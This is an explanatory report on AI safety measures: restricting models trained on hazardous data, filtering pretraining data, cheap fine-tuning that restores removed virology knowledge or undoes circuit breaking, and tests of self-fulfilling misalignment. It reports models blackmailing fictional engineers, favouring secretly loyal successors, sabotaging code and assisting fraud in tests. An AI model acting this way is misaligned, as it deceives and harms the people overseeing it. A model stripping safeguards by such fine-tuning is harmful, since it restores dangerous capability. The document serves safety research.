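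Two months later, NIH called these rules a temporary pause in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) and asked for ways to lift it safely. The agency was worried that a model might memorise participants' data and later reveal it.

The notice is the closest existing precedent for tying a model's release to its training data, but its rationale only partly applies to hazardous data. A model trained on patients' genomes is a privacy risk if someone can extract a patient's genome from it, so a training method that reliably prevented this would remove most of the case for restricting the model. A model trained on experiments with dangerous viruses could be hazardous without reproducing a single measurement, because it may have learned a general pattern that it can apply to a new virus. Preventing memorisation would not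 make that model safe to release. A model might also train on a little restricted virology data and learn nothing useful from it, in which case restricting the model would not protect anyone.

So inheritance is a sensible starting assumption for hazardous data, but a developer could overturn it by showing that the model lacks the dangerous ability. The test would have to be demanding, because a model that fails a set of questions might still recover the knowledge after some fine-tuning, as Roland and colleagues found with unlearning.

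An inheritance rule would also push developers towards separate variants. If a company trained its main model on even a small amount of restricted data, the whole model would count as a derivative of that data, and the company could no longer offer it to the public. To keep the main model public, the company would have to leave the data out or use it to train a separate model.

NIH's draft policy hints at a way to let outsiders benefit from such a model without giving it to them. Geneticists use imputation servers to fill in missing parts of a genome by comparing it with a reference panel drawn from other people's data. A researcher uploads an incomplete genome and gets back a fuller one, but never receives the panel. NIH currently allows these servers to use controlled data only in limited cases. It has asked for comments on letting approved users build their own, provided that they protect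 the underlying data and meet NIH's security standards, and that a federal agency funds or operates the server. A developer could similarly offer a restricted variant over an API, but a virology model's answers could themselves be hazardous, so the developer would have to control those too.

### Where the comparison holds

Bloomfield and colleagues are right to claim only that their Biosecurity Data Levels share a name with biosafety levels, because stealing a file is very different from stealing a virus. Someone stealing a virus has to remove a sample, keep it alive and know how to grow it, whereas a thief can copy a dataset or model weights perfectly in minutes and leave the original in place. None of UK Biobank's controls for detecting exposed data picked up the Xianyu listings.

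An escaped virus is sometimes easier to contain than a leaked file. When SARS escaped from a Beijing laboratory in 2004, nine people fell ill and one of them died. Health workers ended the outbreak by finding and isolating the patients' contacts, which worked because infected people develop symptoms and the virus needs new hosts to survive. A leaked file can sit unnoticed on a hard drive for years. Institutions can promise to delete their copies, but UK Biobank's experience with 700 institutions suggests that such promises give little assurance that the data is gone.

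Biosafety rules are also easier to enforce because they apply to physical facilities. A BSL-4 laboratory has airlocks and waste treatment that an inspector can examine, and it cannot be set up in an ordinary home. Large training runs need conspicuous data centres, so inspectors could plausibly visit the company that trains a restricted variant. Inspection stops being practical once the weights are out, because fine-tuning or running a model takes much less equipment. Trusted research environments restore some of this visibility by making everyone work in the same place, but they are expensive. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform so that small laboratories can afford to comply.

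People also follow rules more readily when they are the ones at risk. A careless virologist may be the first to catch the disease, which gives the whole laboratory a reason to care about the safety cabinets. Someone who mishandles genomic data puts the participants at risk instead. Those participants consented to take part and can withdraw. By May 22, 158 had confirmed their withdrawal from UK Biobank. The victims of a pandemic would have had no such choice. Developers and their customers would also be in danger, but the risk to each of them may be too small to change how they handle passwords.

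Biosafety levels guard mainly against accidents. An air filter works regardless of the researcher's intentions, but it can't stop a trained employee from stealing a vial, so the Select Agent Program adds background checks. Tiered AI releases have to guard against deliberate misuse from the start, and vetting can fall well short of preventing it. In the Xianyu case, the people who misused the accounts were not the people UK Biobank had vetted. Tiered releases also need to prevent accidents. A well-meaning scientist could post restricted weights by mistake, as researchers did with participants' records on GitHub, and attackers would then not need to steal them.

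The method of assigning levels is the hardest part to transfer. WHO now relies on local staff to assess their own work. Bloomfield and colleagues would leave much less to local judgement. A scientist would apply set rules to propose a level before collecting any data, and a committee would review it. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) leans towards WHO's approach. In its comments on NIH's draft policy, it asked for a flexible, risk-based framework instead of rigid lists of data types, and for explicit support for AI development inside controlled environments.

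Bloomfield and colleagues have the better argument about releasing pathogen data. A laboratory can inspect its own equipment and judge how well its staff follow procedures, but the danger comes from models it can't observe, which strangers will later train on its data. A board can also later correct a level that was too strict, but not one that was too loose. A finished model is closer to a laboratory procedure, since evaluators can examine what it does. Its level could start at that of its training data and move up or down after testing.

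### Which precedent fits which part

Biosafety levels are most useful inside the company that trains a restricted variant. The weights are kept in known buildings, a limited number of employees handle them, and the company can match its precautions to the hazard before training begins. Inspectors could check those precautions much as they check a laboratory's. NIH's system is the better guide for giving outside users access. It already requires an application tied to a stated purpose and an agreement not to pass the data on, and by default it applies the restrictions on data to models trained on that data. The system also needs the audits that NIH has neglected.

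GISAID's lighter registration would suit BDL-1 data such as bare viral genomes, where speed matters and the hazard is lower. A trusted research environment is the closest match for the most hazardous data, provided that its operator checks what users take out and keeps the trained models inside. A vaccine laboratory could fine-tune a virology variant there and query it without holding the weights.

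None of these precedents covers text that is already public. NIH restricts a model because the data used to train it was restricted. A developer sorting a web-scale corpus would often be withholding a model trained on public text, such as virology papers that anyone can read in a library. No data agreement would cover that model, so the developer would have to justify the restriction entirely by what the model can do with the papers that an ordinary reader can't. The fiction variant is even further from the precedents. The novels would still be on sale and would pose no risk to patient privacy or of releasing a pathogen. The developer would be restricting the model because of how the stories might affect its behavior.

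## What a model loses when hazardous data are left out

A developer that keeps virology papers out of a public model's training data expects the model to be worse at virology. The filtering could fail if the model works out much of the subject from the remaining text, or if someone later teaches it the missing material at little expense. Researchers have tested both possibilities by training matched sets of models from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data. Filtering makes models worse at the chosen subject, usually with little harm to their other abilities. How long the effect lasts depends mostly on whether outsiders can retrain the model.

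Most of these experiments use stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. For language models, a common test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on weapons-related material that is harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25% right.

### Language models

Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models at Anthropic, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of training examples for each. With their best filter, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because they count only points above the 25% expected from guessing, which fell from 8.7 to 5.8. At that setting they found no significant drop in harmless abilities, including ordinary chemistry and biology, although the mathematics scores were noisy across settings.

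The effect is small, but the unfiltered model beat guessing by less than nine points, so it had learned little of the material to begin with. The experiment therefore can't show how much knowledge a more capable model would lose through filtering. Chen and colleagues also left to later work the question of whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

*Deep Ignorance* tested filtering on more capable models. O'Brien and his colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, enough for the unfiltered one to reach 50% on the biology questions in WMDP. They trained the filtered models for just as long, repeating some of the remaining text to replace what they had removed. Their stricter filter used only the keyword list and discarded about 8% of the pretraining documents. The milder filter differed only in the last stage of training, when a classifier could restore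 documents that the keywords had flagged.

The researchers also had to repair the test, because a model could score 46% on these biology questions by always picking the longest answer. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that measures which answer the model rates most likely to follow the question, without showing it the options side by side. On this version, the filtered models did no better than guessing.

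The stricter filter slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam covering 57 subjects. The milder filter caused no notable loss on MMLU or on tests of reading and common sense. In their summary of *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and his colleagues say they were surprised that discarding so much harmless text did so little damage, and suspect that developers are more likely to filter too little than too much. But their test of harmless biology stopped at college level and excluded MMLU's virology questions because they overlap with the hazardous material. A working virologist would probably notice losses that a college exam doesn't measure.

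Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With the version of token filtering that replaces medical words with a blank marker, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to reducing the computing by a factor of only about 30.

Rathi and Radford asked their models how adults usually get botulism. The unfiltered model's answer correctly described food contaminated with a particular bacterium. The document-filtered model's answer listed undercooked meat and fungal toxins, among other causes, and one of the token-filtered models' answers listed bullying and social media. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology, the nearest permitted subject, and had no visible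 effect on other sciences or non-scientific subjects.

Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering makes a model harder to control, since a model that knows little about a subject might not recognise the questions it ought to refuse. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The token-filtered model, which had never seen the medical words, refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that refusing a whole subject only requires a model to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Finer rules would be harder to teach, since the token-filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A developer that wanted its public model to discuss vaccines but not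 viral engineering might have this problem if it had filtered out both.

### Answering from a document in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data lacks the facts that were removed, but it can still use them when they appear in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and his colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Given only the question, the filtered models scored close to chance. When the prompt included the abstract, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model.

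Models can now search the web as they work, so a filtered model may be able to look up much of what was left out of its training data. O'Brien and his colleagues reply that someone who can search with the model's help could also search without it. That is a fair answer for questions like theirs, which a non-expert can easily answer after reading the abstract. It is less reassuring for a project that requires combining dozens of papers, where the model would help by reading and connecting them quickly.

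Circuit breaking, which is further training meant to disrupt the model's internal processing whenever hazardous material comes up, worked better against this problem. A model trained this way did badly on the questions even when given the abstract. On its own, however, circuit breaking is fragile. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid it, although the articles taught the model nothing about biological threats. The filtered models knew no more about those threats after the same fine-tuning. Filtering and circuit breaking together protect against more kinds of attack than either does alone, but no combination tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text.

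A filtered model's ability to read unfamiliar material can be useful to a developer that keeps the model on its own computers. O'Brien and his colleagues suggest letting trusted users connect the model to a restricted library of dual-use knowledge. A vaccine laboratory could then have the model look up the answer to its antibody question, and the developer would not need to train a second model. The laboratory might still get somewhat weaker help, since the filtered models did slightly worse than the unfiltered one even when given the abstract.

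### Protein and genome models

Developers have already released some biological models, which learn from protein or DNA sequences, with viral data left out. The training data for ESM3-open excludes a large set of viral proteins, which, according to Maiwald and colleagues, made the model much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on about nine trillion base pairs of DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, including humans. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a 2026 commentary, notes that this made the model worse at representing human viral sequences and making predictions about them.

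In 2025, James Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes that its developers had left out of its training data, and some of its dual-use abilities improved. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much of the original loss this repaired, because there is no Evo 2 trained on all the data to compare it with. Their team, largely from the UK AI Security Institute, published a study in October 2026 that makes this comparison for protein models.

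The researchers trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 50 million protein sequences. The models learned by filling in hidden amino acids. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from families of viruses that infect humans, or 0.11% of the sequences. Two wider filters removed proteins from all viruses that infect eukaryotes (0.26%) and from all viruses (0.88%). The widest also removed similar proteins in other organisms, for a total of 4.8%.

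One test compared a model's ranking of mutations with a ranking based on laboratory measurements of how those mutations change what a protein does. The score is the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Removing all viral proteins from the training data of the 3-billion-parameter model reduced its average score on 31 sets of viral measurements by 0.124, while its average on 186 non-viral sets changed by less than 0.01.

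A fall of 0.124 is nearly half of the unfiltered model's modest score. On 18 of the viral sets, that model scored about 0.26, and the model with the widest filter scored 0.14. Other protein models predict viral mutations better than this design does, and a filter might affect them differently.

The fall in scores was also very uneven across virus families. Scores for Retroviridae, the family that includes HIV, fell by 0.342 across six sets of measurements, which accounts for a little over half of the total fall. On nine sets from the influenza family, scores fell by only 0.018. This is a problem for a filter meant to reduce pandemic risk, because influenza is one of the viruses it would most need to cover. When Maiwald and colleagues tested how well the larger models predicted hidden amino acids, the filter reduced performance most in families that the unfiltered model had handled well. The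 influenza scores may therefore have changed little because the model had never learned much about influenza, in which case filtering would have a larger effect on a better model. The model may also be able to predict influenza mutations from what it knows of other proteins, in which case a filter would do little good at any model size.

In models with 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but damaged viral predictions only about 60% more. If this holds for other models, a developer could put a small share of its biological data in the restricted tier and still get much of the benefit of the widest filter.

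### Why filtering has more effect on larger models

Filtering had no significant effect on mutation scores in the three smallest protein models. A gap between the filtered and unfiltered models appeared at 650 million parameters and was nearly twice as large at 3 billion. Rathi and Radford found the same pattern with medical text, and Roland and colleagues found it in language models of up to 5 billion parameters.

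Leaving out viral data changes little for a tiny model, which can't make much use of the data, but larger models lose more because they would have learned more from it. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered protein model gained 0.196 on viral measurements, while the one trained without viral proteins gained 0.071. Both gained about 0.23 on non-viral proteins.

Rathi and Radford's slowdown figure can be derived in the same way. Suppose an unfiltered model's error on medical text falls with training compute *C* as *aC*^(−α), and a filtered model's error falls more slowly, as *bC*^(−β), with β smaller than α. Let *C*₀ be the compute at which the unfiltered model makes as many errors as the filtered model does at *C*. Setting the two errors equal gives

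*C* / *C*₀ = (*b*/*a*)^(1/α) × *C*^(1 − β/α).

The left side is the slowdown. Since β is smaller than α, the exponent on the right is positive, so the slowdown grows with training compute. If β were half of α, a hundredfold increase in compute would make the slowdown ten times larger. Rathi and Radford read their figures off measured curves instead of using this formula, but they do find a smaller exponent for the filtered models.

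The filtered models still improved with size, though more slowly, so a large enough filtered model could match an unfiltered one that people already consider dangerous. A developer therefore needs to check what its filtered model can do, as well as how far it trails an otherwise identical unfiltered model.

The trend also may not continue in larger models. If very capable models can learn from the few examples that slip past a filter, as Rathi and Radford warn, or from a few placed in the prompt, filtering would become less effective above some model size. The largest language model in these experiments has 6.9 billion parameters and did not match the best open models of its size, so a developer of a leading model would have to extrapolate from these results.

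### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Studies differ widely on how much fine-tuning it takes to restore what a filter removed. The lowest estimate comes from *DETER*, in which Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from web text, trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters on the rest, and then fine-tuned them on medical papers.

| Study | Largest model | Measure of recovery | Fine-tuning data | Result |
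|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion parameters | Predicting the text of medical papers | 0.1 million tokens | Matched the unfiltered model |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion | Answering questions related to biological threats | 305 million tokens | Still below the unfiltered model |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Predicting hidden amino acids in viral proteins | 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens | Matched the unfiltered model |

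In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered model still lagged behind an unfiltered one after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on scientific papers about the forbidden subject. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within several hundred steps. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that such a run costs only roughly $50 at current rental prices, since O'Brien and his colleagues carried out four in about 17 hours on two high-end chips. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that someone could reverse the safeguard for under $100.

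Ten thousand steps is far more than it took to break earlier safeguards, but the 305 million tokens involved are only about 0.06% of the text the model was pretrained on. The $100 figure slightly understates the attacker's cost, because the run it is based on did not close the gap completely. O'Brien and his colleagues don't put much weight on this. They accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps could almost certainly run thousands, and that a few thousand more would add very little to the cost.

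They expect getting good data to be an attacker's main obstacle. Their attack used 24,453 papers already collected for WMDP, whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. An attacker starting from nothing might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help, and hazardous material would be harder to assemble than a harmless proxy. This is a plausible guess, since nobody has measured how a dataset's quality affects the attack.

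For protein models, that obstacle is mostly missing because the sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that restoring the 3-billion-parameter model's ability to fill in viral proteins would cost $47 to $79 in computing, and that restoring its average score on viral mutations would cost about $20. The repaired model became slightly worse at predicting non-viral proteins. When the researchers further trained the repaired and unfiltered models on the same laboratory measurements, the two scored almost the same on viral mutations.

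Training the filtered model on non-viral measurements alone restored some of the viral ability, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's starting score. The encyclopedia articles in *Deep Ignorance* had no such effect. This is probably because skill at ranking mutations carries over from one protein to another, whereas a model has to learn a fact about a particular pathogen from data that contain it. The filtered protein model still trailed an unfiltered one that had received the same extra training.

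Glarou and Jaggi's estimate of 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, is the hardest to reconcile with the others. O'Brien and his colleagues used about three thousand times as many without full success. Much of the difference probably comes from the test, which measured how well a model predicts the next word of a medical paper. That depends partly on medical knowledge and partly on knowing how medical papers are written, and a model trained on web pages could pick up the style from a small sample. The unfiltered model it had to match was also trained on web pages but got no such practice. Matching its score is therefore weak evidence that a model has relearned medicine.

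Rathi and Radford use nearly the same measure, so their results on durability need similar caution. They report that their largest token-filtered model needed 13 times as much fine-tuning as one that had undergone unlearning. Glarou and Jaggi found a ratio of only about 1.5 at 1 billion parameters, but they applied unlearning to an already filtered model, which may have made it more resistant to fine-tuning.

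Two studies disagree about how model size affects recovery. Rathi and Radford found that larger models recover after fine-tuning equal to a smaller share of their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found the reverse. Part of the disagreement comes from the experimental setups. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, so the share could shrink even if the amount of fine-tuning stayed the same, whereas Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining text. This difference doesn't explain why Maiwald and colleagues' medium-sized models also needed more fine-tuning tokens than their small ones. The larger protein models learned faster at each step but had more to recover.

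Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the rising cost of repair could become a serious obstacle for much larger models, but the evidence for this is weak. Their largest model needs about four times as much computing per token as the next largest, which could account for the whole increase in cost between them. If the number of tokens stayed constant, repairing a model a thousand times larger would cost about $80,000, which might stop a lone attacker but not a well-funded group.

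Developers may be able to make the knowledge harder to restore. Glarou and Jaggi interrupted pretraining every 50 steps to make the model slightly worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had filtered out. This raised the fine-tuning needed to match the unfiltered model about threefold in their smallest model and twentyfold in their largest, with little damage to general abilities. Even so, the largest model needed only about two million tokens of fine-tuning. After a longer fine-tuning attack, the larger models trained this way did about as badly on medical questions as token-filtered ones, so the advantage over token filtering may be temporary.

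O'Brien and his colleagues had tried something similar by adding false documents about biological threats to the training data. This hardly slowed the attack, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit quirks in the questions.

### Hosted models and open weights

These costs matter much less when the developer keeps the weights, because users can retrain the model only if the developer offers fine-tuning as a service, and the developer can then inspect their data. Jailbreaks don't help much either. O'Brien and his colleagues attacked their filtered models with prompts designed to draw out the missing knowledge but recovered little of it, especially on the harder version of the test.

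Users of a hosted model can still paste in a paper, but the developer can detect this through monitoring. Rathi and Radford expect filtering to make such monitoring more effective, because an advanced model that lacks the background would have to reason at length about a dangerous task, giving a classifier much more to examine than a short answer from memory. For hosted models, the second premise of the argument for separate variants holds fairly well, at least for broad subjects such as medicine and virology.

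O'Brien and his colleagues claim only that filtering makes open-weight models resistant to tampering, not robust. They hope it will be enough against people who can't get good data, and it does stop someone who has no hazardous text. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that developers may also have to control access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them.

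How well filtering protects an open model depends on what data an attacker can find. An attacker can easily download published virology and fine-tune the model on it. But if the developer left out new measurements that laboratories kept under the controls proposed for BDL-3 and BDL-4 data, the attacker would have nothing to fine-tune on. The models that Maiwald and colleagues trained lost ability mostly on the virus families missing from training, which gives this approach some support.

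Developers also benefit when a lost capability is cheap to restore. Rathi and Radford propose offering a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. They think the developer could produce the fully capable model by training the filtered one on the withheld text. The protein experiments suggest this can work, since the repaired model was about as good with viral proteins as one trained on everything from the start. Making a variant for a vaccine laboratory might then cost far less than a second pretraining run.

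## Fiction in the training data and the case for a separate fiction model

Leaving stories about murderous computers out of the training data is meant to improve a model's behavior, which is harder to measure than the reduced knowledge of virology expected from leaving out virology papers. If such stories do make a general model behave worse, a developer could train it without them and include them in the training data for a second model intended for writers.

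Alex Turner's 2025 post called this worry *self-fulfilling misalignment*. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

### How reading could change conduct

A pretrained model continues text. If a developer tells it that it is an AI assistant, it draws on descriptions of AIs in its training data, including those from many films and novels in which AIs turn on people. Transformer describes an experiment that shows how such descriptions can affect a model's behaviour. Researchers fine-tuned a model on statements including that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent makes it. When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

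The same article reports that during training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's published experiments, probably because it had trained on the transcripts. Those transcripts were research, so a filter aimed only at novels and films would have missed them.

A science fiction writer who commented on the article offers a rival explanation for why real AIs sometimes act like fictional ones. The writer argues that fictional AIs seize power because power helps with almost any goal, and that a sufficiently intelligent real AI would reach the same conclusion without being trained on such stories. Both explanations could be partly right. Turner calls self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical", although he thinks the mechanism is probably real. Testing it requires matched models that differ only in their training data about AI.

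### Removing discussion of AI

Tice and colleagues trained such models and gave them 4,174 questions. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned but would help an AI pursue almost any goal. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals.

About two thirds of the questions drew on articles, essays and podcasts about AI risk, and the rest on a textbook. For each article question, the researchers had other AI models write thousands of documents in which an AI in a similar position behaves well, and thousands more in which it behaves badly. They had none written for the textbook questions, so those questions test whether an effect extends beyond the situations in the documents.

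The filter discarded any document that mentioned an AI company, a fictional villain such as HAL 9000, or a general AI term such as "large language models". It also discarded documents that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "kills" or "dangerous". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, much of it harmless, including a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a free course on professional networking. Technical terms such as "neural networks" were among the most common triggers, so the filter removed a good deal of engineering text as well as fiction.

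The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column gives the results after post-training, in which the researchers fine-tuned every model in the same way on conversations, refusals and examples of preferred answers.

| Training text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
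| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Ordinary text, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| The same bad examples, only at the end of pretraining | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Ordinary text, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| The same good examples, only at the end of pretraining | 1% | 1% | 15% |
| Most discussion of AI removed, plus AIs behaving well | 4% | 4% | 16% |

Before post-training, filtering nearly halved the rate of misaligned choices on the textbook questions. Post-training reduced filtering's advantage on the article questions from 14 percentage points to four, though the advantage was still ten points when the prompt described the models as AI assistants. Adding good examples helped much more than filtering, and in models trained on them, filtering made little further difference after post-training.

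The third row shows the oddest result. A model trained on extra documents about AIs behaving badly behaved better after post-training than one trained on almost no documents about AI. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behavior easier to correct in post-training. Timing seems to matter a great deal, though, because the same kind of document did lasting harm when the researchers added it only at the end of pretraining.

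The researchers conclude that filtering adds too little to justify the difficulty of doing it at scale and the risk of losing useful data. That is a reasonable reading of their results, but the experiment is small. They trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world. The good examples also closely resembled the situations in the article questions, which may have made them look more effective than they were, although the textbook results suggest that the benefit extended beyond those situations.

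The researchers also tried fiction as a remedy. They added helpful AIs to public-domain stories, such as a steadfast AI companion for Huckleberry Finn, and tried a second set of stories about a virtuous character with an invented name. Neither set worked nearly as well as the short documents about high-stakes choices, possibly because most of a story's words describe plot and scenery. If stories also have less effect when they set a bad example, an essay arguing that AIs will deceive people could do more damage than a novel in which one does. In that case, a developer worried about conduct would be wrong to start by separating out novels.

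### Anthropic's remedy

Anthropic had a practical reason to look into this, since its Claude 4 models had blackmailed fictional engineers in tests. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether some part of training had encouraged this by mistake, but mostly blamed gaps in the safety training, which left the model to fall back on its pretraining.

Most of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, but in the tests the model worked on its own with tools such as email. In a related test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. This is consistent with the model continuing a story about some AI instead of acting as the character its developers had trained.

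This evidence supports pretraining as the source more clearly than it supports fiction in particular. The researchers worked with already pretrained models, so they never tested what would happen without the stories. They say only that science fiction is the most likely source. In its public statement, Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026), a broader category that would include news coverage and the AI safety literature.

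Anthropic addressed the problem by adding text to the training data. Kutasov and colleagues had a model write stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In one experiment, training a model on such stories and a large set of documents about the constitution reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In another, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories described how the character stayed calm or set a boundary in an ordinary difficult conversation.

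Stories therefore worked better for Anthropic than for Tice and colleagues, who suspect their models may have been too small to apply lessons from low-stakes fiction to high-stakes choices. Anthropic's stories also explained why the characters acted as they did, which may have helped. But Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories matter, and that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

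Their most efficient method used no fiction. They trained a model on conversations in which it advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. About three million tokens of these conversations reduced the average rate of misconduct on three tests from 22% to about 1%. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with these methods among others, never used blackmail in the tests.

Models still misbehave despite better training text. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which leading models sabotaged code, assisted fraud and coached whistleblowers. A fiction filter probably would not have prevented all of this, because some of it, such as coaching a whistleblower, hardly resembles what HAL 9000 does.

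### Why a model may need bad examples

Removing bad examples could also leave a model unable to recognise bad conduct. The best experimental support for this objection comes from research on toxic language, such as insults and slurs. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of about one billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%.

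They expected toxic data to help because of how a network stores concepts. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, and a network with more concepts than dimensions has to let some directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, taken over all other concepts *j*,

where each *v* is a vector of length one that points in a concept's direction. A value of 0 means that the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and a value of 1 means that it lies along the same line as another. In a toy network, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. Lower entanglement is useful for control. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the one for, say, anger, a developer who suppresses the first will also damage the model's ability to write about the second.

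The larger models behaved much as this predicts. Before any intervention, the model trained with 10% toxic data was more toxic than the clean one, scoring 49.5 against 41.4 on a 100-point scale. The researchers then shifted both models' internal activity away from the toxic direction as they generated text, a technique called steering. With weak steering, the model trained with toxic data scored 16.3 and the clean one 36.3, and the two remained about equally good at predicting ordinary text. Training on preferred answers also worked better on the model trained with toxic data. The benefit began to shrink when toxic data exceeded 10%.

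So a developer that judged its data by testing the model straight after pretraining would draw the wrong conclusion. The models trained on text about badly behaved AIs throughout pretraining show a similar reversal. The comparison is limited because a slur is visible in a single sentence, while a deceptive plan may look innocent at every step. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the cleanest training data produces the best-behaved product.

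Personality tests support the same conclusion. Before post-training, Tice and colleagues' filtered model gave more answers indicating psychopathy and similar traits than their unfiltered model did. The filtered model's scores were closer to those from random guessing, probably because it had learned little about how an AI is supposed to behave.

A developer can keep the subject matter and change how the text presents it. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite harmful web pages so that they explained what was wrong. For example, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The training also used filtering, examples of polite refusals, moral lessons and markers that flag harmful passages. Harmful requests succeeded 8.4% of the time against the resulting 1.7-billion-parameter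 model, down from 38.8%, though the model also refused somewhat more harmless requests. These figures reflect all the methods together, so they don't show how much the rewriting contributed.

Rewriting suits web pages better than novels. A thriller turned into a lesson on why the computer was wrong would teach a model about the misconduct, but it would do little to help a model write thrillers. Markers leave the original text intact. Maini and colleagues trained their model to predict the marker wherever harmful text appeared, then had it choose continuations unlikely to lead to one. Transformer notes that a model can also learn the pattern from labels and apply it to stories nobody labelled, whereas a filter has to catch roughly 90% of the bad examples to work. A developer could mark stories about hostile AIs and switch off the avoidance when a novelist asks for a villain, so one set of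 weights would serve both groups.

### Violent and sexual fiction for adults

People also use "fiction model" to mean a chatbot that will write violent or sexual stories for adults. The concern with these chatbots is who reads the output, and companies have handled it with age checks.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an adult mode for ChatGPT. According to TechSpot, he said it would let verified adults create erotica but would not turn the chatbot into a pornography generator. OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that it was building a system to predict users' ages. Users whose age was uncertain would be treated as under 18, and adults could prove otherwise.

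The company delayed the mode twice and shelved it in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that the company wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. The mode still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Grok, a competing chatbot, has looser restrictions and a "Spicy" mode.

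OpenAI did go ahead with the age checks, but used them to restrict teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, from August 2026, says the company automatically moves users it estimates to be under 18 into a version with stronger protections. This version limits violent, sexual and romantic role-play, according to *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The system estimates age from signals such as the topics a user discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and the age of the account, and it can override the birth date the user gave. If it mistakes an adult for a minor, the adult can send a selfie or identity document to Persona, an outside company, and OpenAI then lifts the restrictions.

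These announcements describe age checks and content settings but don't mention different training data. If a selfie can lift an account's restrictions, the teenage and adult versions are most likely the same model with different safeguards.

That is probably the right design for this purpose. A teenager who gets around the restrictions may read something unsuitable, which is bad but does not give anyone a dangerous capability. Filtering the training data could also make the teenage version less safe. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity, and a chatbot for teenagers needs to recognise abuse when a child describes it.

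### Whether to train the second model

No lab is known to have trained a separate fiction model for safety reasons. The closest public example is a pair of models that Tice and colleagues released, one trained on data with ordinary discussion of AI and the other on data with most of that discussion removed. They made the models to compare them, and the removed text included far more than fiction.

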